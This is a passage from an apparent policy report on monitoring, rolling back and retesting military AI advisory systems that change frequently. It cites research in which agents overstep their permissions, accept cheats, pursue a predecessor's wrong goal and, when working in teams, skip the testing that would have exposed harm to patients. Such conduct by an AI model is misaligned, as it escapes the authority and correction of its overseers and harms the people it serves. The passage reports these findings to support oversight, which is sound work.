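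A team can also become less safe because its members leave a problem to one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, catching 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

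The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. Programs built by teams usually caught fewer sepsis cases than those built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Results from a single agent, or from a team on one task, therefore do not predict how a team will behave on another task.

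Another model read the transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix the problem. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any agent's work. At the headquarters, one agent might translate intercepts, another count vehicles and a third rank options, while none checks whether anyone has identified the convoy. A safety lead could make that check. However, the experiments used only Claude models, and a lead based on the same model as its team may miss the same problems.

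### What to monitor

The headquarters needs a dated copy of everything that shapes the agent's input, including its notes, standing instructions, self-written strategies and tools. Comparing today's copy with last week's shows what changed. To check whether the change matters, staff can give a fixed set of test reports to two copies of the system, a read-only one with the live system's current memory and conversation history and one with an empty memory. If only the first copy's answers get worse over time, the accumulated material is the likely cause. With a few dozen reports, this method can reveal a new habit but not a rare failure.

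A program can also check the retrieved notes before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97% and 98% of memory-related violations in their two simulated offices. Its published scores imply that only about half of its warnings were correct in one office and 40% in the other. Those shares would probably be lower in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. A warning could prompt the system to answer without the suspicious notes.

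If the live system has gone wrong, staff can neutralise one note at a time and rerun the case to find which one changed the outcome. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses this approach to identify harmful memories, but testing every retrieved note this way is too slow for live use.

Checking an agent's outputs one at a time can miss failures. An agent might look up a village, redirect a drone and draft a strike request, all of which it is allowed to do, but never have an officer confirm the target. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence of actions as the unit to test. Replaying a sequence can be informative because some failures recur. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers ran each task four times. When an agent exceeded its permissions at least once on a task, it did so in about 83% to 86% of that task's runs on average. Replays require complete logs. *Springdrift*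 (2026) kept such logs for a persistent agent over 23 days so that its developers could reconstruct its decisions.

Staff monitoring a group of agents should record how often each agent misbehaves, how often the group does, and whose work each agent had read beforehand. If ten of 100 agents each apply an unsupported "hostile" label, the errors might be independent. If nine of the ten had just read the first one's summary, the behaviour is probably spreading. If each case leads to an average of 1.5 new ones, a single case produces about eight new cases in the fifth round and 58 in the tenth. At an average of 0.5, the behaviour soon dies out. An alarm based only on each agent's own record could miss the start of the spread, because each agent may have made just one error.

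### What a reset costs

Erasing the memory removes bad notes along with useful ones. Xiong and colleagues measured how much useful experience is worth by giving three agents the same starting examples and then following different rules for adding to them. The table shows how often each agent succeeded:

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
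| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that an AI judge approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work checked against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Freezing the memory worked better than storing everything, but worse than storing only checked work. The AI judge helped a great deal with health records, but the driving agent did worse with the memories the judge selected than with a frozen memory. A headquarters often has no correct answer to check the agent's work against. It could store only cases that an investigation has settled, but the agent would then learn slowly.

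Shortening an agent's history instead of resetting it is also risky. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of dependent steps reduced an agent's odds of success by about 36%, or by about 50% when the history was compressed. An agent in the middle of a long operation may need details that a reset would delete.

Starting a new session can help when the problem comes from the conversation. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate of cheating was 39%.

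Deleting a bad note may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it and stored the results. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape the agent's later experience, from which the agent derives the rule again. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists how to remove corrupted memory without losing useful learning as an open question. The headquarters can make this easier by recording which notes the agent retrieved for each recommendation. If the note about the lucky strike turns out to be harmful, staff can then find later notes based on it and quarantine those too, while keeping the rest of the memory.

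## Limits, rollback and re-testing after a change

The headquarters can quarantine a harmful note only after someone has found it. Before anyone finds a fault, it can also restrict what its model may do and prepare to restore an earlier version. Engineers have the most experience with such restrictions in aircraft, where the limits are easy to state.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance pairs a learned component with a simpler one that engineers have verified. In an aircraft, for example, the learned controller normally flies. A monitor checks many times a second whether the aircraft is about to leave set bounds, and if it is, the simpler controller takes over as a fallback. Engineers have to prove only that the monitor switches in time and that the fallback works from wherever it takes over, so they don't have to prove anything about the learned controller.

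F-16 fighters carry a system that protects human pilots in the same way. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. If the path comes too close to the ground on a stored map, the system takes control and flies that path. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

A simplified calculation shows where such a bound comes from. If an aircraft is diving at speed v and angle θ, and the fallback can pull up with a net acceleration of a, the aircraft levels out along part of a circle:

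**height lost = (v² ÷ a) × (1 − cos θ)**

If the aircraft is diving at 60 degrees and 200 metres a second, it loses 500 metres of height during a pull-up with a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. A half-second delay before the pull-up adds about 87 metres to the loss. The monitor therefore has to act at a height of at least 587 metres, plus a margin for errors in the map. Acting at 1,000 metres would also be safe, but it would interrupt many harmless dives.

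None of these numbers depends on the learned controller's weights, so an update doesn't invalidate the proof. Suppose the controller would cross the bound on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor or fallback fails once in every 10,000 times the aircraft needs it. Together they fail on one flight in 10 million. If an update makes the controller ten times worse, the combined rate is still only one in a million. This assumes that the two fail independently, and a faulty altimeter could mislead both. Logging takeovers is also a good way to detect drift, because a jump from one takeover in 1,000 flights to one in 100 is visible without anyone having to establish the true conditions on each flight.

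Such protection can give developers a lot of freedom to change software, as it did on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Its builders designed it to imitate other aircraft, so it already had automatic trips that cut off an experimental program and returned control to a safety pilot if, for example, the forces on the aircraft exceeded a limit. DARPA reported in 2024 that test teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023 and included the first dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

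This is evidence that a team can change learned software quickly without losing an aircraft, but it is weak evidence of how reliable the AI was. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a takeover, the zero-failure formula would show only that the AI needed one on fewer than 13% of flights, and the software kept changing between flights. The protection also covers only what the bounds describe, so a controller could keep a safe height and distance throughout a fight and still attack the wrong aircraft.

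### Why advice has no equally clear bound

Some limits on weapons are nearly as clear as a minimum height. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing. The time and area limits can be checked with a clock and a navigation system, without any information about the target.

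Run-time assurance needs a quantity that instruments can measure, a limit between safe and unsafe values, and a fallback that is safe to use at any time. A recommendation to strike a convoy has none of these. The important fact is whether the people in the lorries are fighters, and no instrument can measure that. A program can check the recommendation against a list of protected buildings, but this would not have protected the school in Minab if the list had the same outdated label as the target database.

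There is also no fallback as dependable as pulling up. Continuing to watch the lorries is harmless if they carry vegetables, but not if they carry rockets and are ten minutes from a town. The program could withhold the model's ranking and leave the officers to rank the options themselves, which is reasonable if they have an hour and still practise doing it.

A program can enforce rules about the form of a recommendation, for example by blocking any strike ranking with a blank identity field or with coordinates inside an area that friendly forces hold. How much this helps depends on which errors officers already catch. Suppose that, of 100 dangerous recommendations, 60 break one of these rules and the other 40 rest on a mistaken judgement about the target. Officers catch all 60 of the obvious ones and 30 of the rest, which gives the 90% catch rate from the earlier examples. If a program blocks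 the 60, officers still miss ten of the other 40. The filter saves them time and catches obvious errors that a tired officer might miss, but on a normal day it prevents no harmful strikes.

Limits on authority are more useful here than limits on content. The headquarters can let the model write summaries and rank ways of watching a convoy, but withhold any ranking that puts a strike first until a named officer has recorded the evidence for the target's identity. The recommendation may still be wrong, but a change in the model's behaviour cannot by itself reduce the steps required before a strike.

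### Shadow running and staged release

Without a firm bound, the headquarters has to find out how a new version behaves before relying on it. In shadow running, the new version receives the same live reports as the approved one. The system records its answers, but nobody acts on them. Because the inputs are real, the staff avoid much of the difficulty of writing realistic tests, and the model gets fewer signs that it is being tested.

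Shadow running also reduces the work of judging answers. If the two versions put different options first in 2% of 10,000 monthly recommendations, officers have 200 cases to read. At five minutes each, that takes about 17 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. But officers who read only the disagreements will miss errors that both versions make.

Shadow testing also leaves some consequences hidden. If the new version would have recommended a strike but the headquarters kept watching instead, nobody learns what the strike would have hit. Nor does the test show how officers would react to the new version's advice, including whether they would trust it too much, because they never see it. With agents, the test becomes less realistic at every step. If the shadow agent issues a request to move a drone and no drone moves, the next reports it receives don't reflect its decision.

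A staged release puts the new version into real use with only a few users at first. An armed force with 100 headquarters might begin with three. Suppose the new version raises the rate of harmful recommendations from 0.5% to 2%, outcomes take 30 days to become known, and each headquarters receives 10,000 recommendations in that time. The three headquarters would receive 450 more harmful recommendations than before, compared with 15,000 more if all 100 had received the new version at once.

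The choice of the three headquarters matters, because staff at quiet ones that receive no translated intercepts cannot find out whether the new version misreads such intercepts. Users' opinions are a poor basis for moving to the next stage, as OpenAI discovered when its small trial group liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. The staff should write down beforehand which rates have to stay within which limits, and for how many recommendations.

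If a new model arrives every 30 days, the outcomes from the first three headquarters start to come in just as the next model is due. The force then has to skip some versions or release them before the trial has produced any results.

### Rollback

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier approved version. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test organisations to support "capabilities to revert to prior versions or safer modes" for systems in service, along with automatic alerts and ways to disengage a system that performs badly. It also requires them to record when and how often the models are trained and to track changes to models and data by version number.

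That record has to cover the whole system. When Anthropic's programming assistant got worse in 2026, the model's weights had not changed, so restoring old weights would not have helped. The headquarters also needs to restore the system prompt, tools, settings and usually the memory from the same date as the weights. Nobody has tested an old model with last night's memory, and some models kept pursuing a predecessor's wrong goal when they inherited its history.

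The earlier version may no longer suit current conditions. Since the staff replaced it, a ceasefire may have begun or a new drone may have started sending reports in a different format. The earlier version may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed. As a precaution, the staff can keep it running in shadow for a few weeks after an update, so that they know how it handles current reports before they need it.

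A buyer of a closed model also needs the supplier to keep the old version available. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon some leverage, because it requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum doesn't mention earlier versions, so a contract should state how long the supplier will keep each one and the maximum number of hours it may take to restore it.

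Deciding when to roll back is difficult because most alarms may be false. In the table of invented counts at the start, only about 15% of flags were correct. Suppose the same is true of alarms about a new version. Let L be the harm from leaving a bad version in service while the staff investigate, and C the harm from needlessly giving up a good one for the same period. Rolling back at once does less harm on average if:

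**0.15 × L > 0.85 × C**

So L has to be at least 5.7 times C. This will often be true for strike rankings, since a wrongful death outweighs a few days with a slightly worse model, but usually not for the format of the morning summary. The "safer modes" in the manual allow an intermediate response, in which the headquarters switches off strike rankings and keeps the summaries.

After a rollback, officers who have spent a month learning where the new version fails have to remember where the old one failed, and for a while they may not be careful enough in those places. Rollback also doesn't withdraw the advice the faulty version already gave, so staff have to find the orders, drafts and stored notes that came from it and check them again.

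### When US rules require new tests

The strictest American rule, Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Exemptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon needs both approvals again if changes take it outside what officials approved. The changes can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or in the countermeasures that the Pentagon expects from an enemy, so a weapon can need a new review when only the opponent has changed. The directive also requires tests of any change made after the initial operational tests, and monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the environment calls for more tests.

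Under the directive, the modified weapon must "substantially differ", but the directive sets no numerical threshold. Small updates can therefore add up unnoticed. If each monthly update changes 3% of a system's answers, and the changes are independent and never reverse, about 31% of the answers will differ from the approved version's after a year. Someone who compares each version only with last month's will never see more than 3%. The comparison should be with the version the officials last reviewed.

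The 2012 version of the directive gave testers a more mechanical rule, which was to look for new operating states after a software change and test them. That rule suits a missile launcher with separate modes for searching, tracking and firing, because engineers can list the modes and the permitted moves between them. A language model has no such list, and a new sentence in its system prompt can change how it handles every report without creating anything an engineer would recognise as a new state.

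The manual is more specific about learned systems. It requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of data drift, and criteria written in advance for when to retest a system in service. Test plans must name the measurements to repeat when new sensors or data feeds arrive or the threat changes. Testers also keep an independent set of cases that developers never see, and add to it over time. This matters for a system with monthly updates, because a contractor that learns which cases the model failed can fix those cases and leave the underlying weakness in place.

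These rules would suit the headquarters, but neither the manual nor the directive covers its model, which is generative AI and not a weapon. In a letter on the planned revision of the directive, Senator Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked about targeting recommendations from AI decision support systems, the uncovered category to which the headquarters model belongs.

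NSPM-11 required Directive 3000.09 to be revised by early September 2026. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of a complete rewrite. No new version appears to have become public by early December. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the 2023 text lacks specific testing protocols for AI, so a revision could strengthen the rules as well as loosen them. Congress will learn of some exceptions in any case, because a provision of the 2026 defence act, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires waivers to be reported.

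### Changes approved in advance

Other regulators have dealt with the same question by asking whether the developer planned the change. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device that uses AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. It can then make those changes without a new application, but it needs one for a significant change outside the plan.

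The headquarters' contractor could write a plan like this for its monthly fine-tuning:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Fine-tuning on place names from the past 90 days of reports |
| Comparison | The last fully tested version, on the same reports |
| Conditions for release | At least 98% of right answers stay right, and strike rankings don't become more frequent on a fixed set of cases |
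| If a condition fails | The old version stays in service |
| Outside the plan | A new base model, a new tool or a new kind of recommendation |

Such a plan fixes the criteria in advance and lets routine updates go ahead quickly. But it works only for changes that someone can describe beforehand, which excludes a new frontier model every month. A buyer who receives updates through a supplier's interface can write a plan only if the supplier discloses what it intends to change.

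The European Union's AI Act uses a similar distinction. A high-risk system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider documented in advance don't count. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could replace its headquarters model without triggering the rule, but the Act would apply if the police later used the same system.

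European aviation guidance is more cautious about learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. An airline can still receive a better model, but the developer must first train it and show that it is acceptable. Aviation can work under this limit because the laws of physics don't change in response to an aircraft, whereas a military headquarters faces an enemy that adapts to it.

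JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout British defence, including systems that give advice as well as weapons. It requires organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and the level of approval rises with the ethical risk. This implies that a change in what could go wrong should trigger a new decision, however small the change in the software. For example, adding strike rankings to a model that had only written summaries might take one sentence in the system prompt, but the decision should go to someone more senior. The weakness of a rule based on risk is that somebody has to notice that the risk has changed, which is harder than noticing a new version number.

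The two approaches complement each other at the headquarters, because the planned-change rule covers the contractor's monthly updates and the risk rule covers new uses of an unchanged model. Neither would detect gradual changes that an agent makes to its own instructions, because no one proposes them or asks for approval. To detect those, staff need the dated copies and repeated test reports they already use to monitor memory.

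### Thirty days

In 2026, the US has moved towards putting AI models into military use sooner after their release. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January strategy required it to adopt frontier models (the most capable available) within 30 days of release and left the method to future guidance. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that don't come from a statute. The board could presumably waive many of the manual's detailed requirements, because they are the department's own policy.

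NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), dropped its multi-layered reviews before deployment. It kept the principle that commanders remain accountable. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 mandates deployment within a month, but its public text sets no specific deadline for deployment. The text calls for access "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they can bring in new models rapidly. A classified annex may contain stricter requirements.

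The memorandum contains the main ideas of this section. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Its definition of incident response covers detecting, fixing and recovering from a loss of performance, whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. It calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it. It also set an early October deadline for the Pentagon and the intelligence director to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for keeping high-security systems reliable in service. These methods may never be public, because the memorandum allows them to be classified.

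### The case for speed

The White House argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and left the forces dependent on single suppliers, while competitors fielded their own AI with little regard for human oversight. It expects AI to protect troops and make strikes more precise, with less harm to civilians. If that is right, delay also leads to deaths, because the old model keeps making its known errors while testers examine the better one.

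Whether to wait depends on how likely a new version is to be worse and how long a bad one would stay in service. Suppose the old model is wrong in 0.5% of cases. The new one is normally wrong in 0.25%, but there is a chance, q, that it is a bad version with an error rate of 2%. Full testing takes 60 days. If the headquarters adopts the new model at once and keeps it for those 60 days, its expected error rate is:

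**0.25% × (1 − q) + 2% × q**

This is lower than 0.5% as long as q is below one in seven. Littlewood and Strigini worked out a rule for someone who knows only a developer's record. Under that rule, the chance of a bad update falls below one in seven after six good updates in a row. On these numbers, a supplier's decent record would justify adopting an update immediately.

Rollback strengthens the case further. If the staff notice a bad version and return to the old one, they suffer the 2% rate for only part of the 60 days:

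| Days before the staff roll back a bad version | Highest acceptable chance of a bad version |
|---:|---:|
| 60 or more | 1 in 7 |
| 40 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 2 |

A headquarters that can detect and reverse a bad update within ten days could adopt an update with only a 50% chance of being an improvement and still break even on average. One that waits 30 days for outcomes, and then needs ten more to collect enough of them, can accept much less risk. Better monitoring and rollback therefore make faster updates possible, which gives people who want speed and people who want caution a shared reason to invest in them.

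The calculation treats every error alike, which is acceptable for a summary but not for a strike. It also assumes that the rates are averages over many small mistakes. A version that is better on ordinary days but fails in all 100 headquarters on the first day of a war would look excellent until then, and rollback would come too late. The calculation supports quick adoption for work that an officer can correct the next day, but not for strike rankings, where the headquarters should keep the old version until the acceptance test is complete.

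### The capacity to test

Kane and Chaudhry think removing barriers is overdue, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it adopts. The narrow AI it has fielded for years does one task and stays fixed, they argue, whereas generative models do many tasks and keep changing, so testing a model once and deploying it indefinitely no longer works. A generative model's reliability also varies greatly between tasks, so a good result on one is weak evidence about another.

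They add that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. The Pentagon's record gives some support to the view that a deadline alone is not enough. It set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the date and said nothing about their status.

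The workload has grown as well. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or lawyers. If each supplier released a new model every three months, one would arrive about every 11 days. A team that needs 60 days for the headquarters' acceptance test could examine six of the 32 models released each year, so the Pentagon would need more than five such teams to test them all for this one use.

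The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes NSPM-11 more favourably, as an attempt to require speed and safeguards together. Kane and Chaudhry reply in effect that the memorandum demands both but doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct money to it. They are right about the money but slightly overstate the case on responsibility, since the memorandum assigns the job of writing test methods. It doesn't specify who will run the tests on each new model, or who can stop a deployment if the model fails.

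Congress had already begun to fill part of this gap. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a common framework for assessing models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and periods for validating models, and the depth of assessment must depend on the risk of each use. It can also allow the use of other agencies' assessments, which would avoid repeating general tests and leave more time for tests specific to a headquarters. Another section of the act orders the creation of AI sandboxes, isolated computing environments for experiments and training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These could be suitable for running old patrol reports through a new model.

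The timetables set by Congress and by the White House overlap:

| Deadline | Task | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Create the assessment team | Congress |
| 3 September 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09 | White House |
| 3 October 2026 | Submit standard test methods for review | White House |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in each area | Congress |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the assessment framework | Congress |
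| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | Congress |

A headquarters that replaced its model every 30 days from January 2026 would use about 24 models before the last of these dates, around 17 of them before the framework existed.

Some dangerous systems could escape assessment altogether, because a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, a link to important information systems, and a role in the department's operations or other functions. A tool that ranks strikes for 200 officers would not qualify, whereas a widely used personnel system might. The number of users is a poor guide to how many people a fault could kill, though it is a reasonable guide to how many the fault will inconvenience.

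Section 1533 also sets a single deadline for assessing major systems, but no explicit rule for what happens if one changes afterwards. The U.S. Congress text would allow such a rule in the validation periods that the framework must contain. If the team defines these periods only in months, an assessment could remain valid on paper through a dozen model changes. Tying them to the version would avoid this, because approval would lapse whenever the weights, instructions or tools changed beyond a plan the assessors had already accepted.
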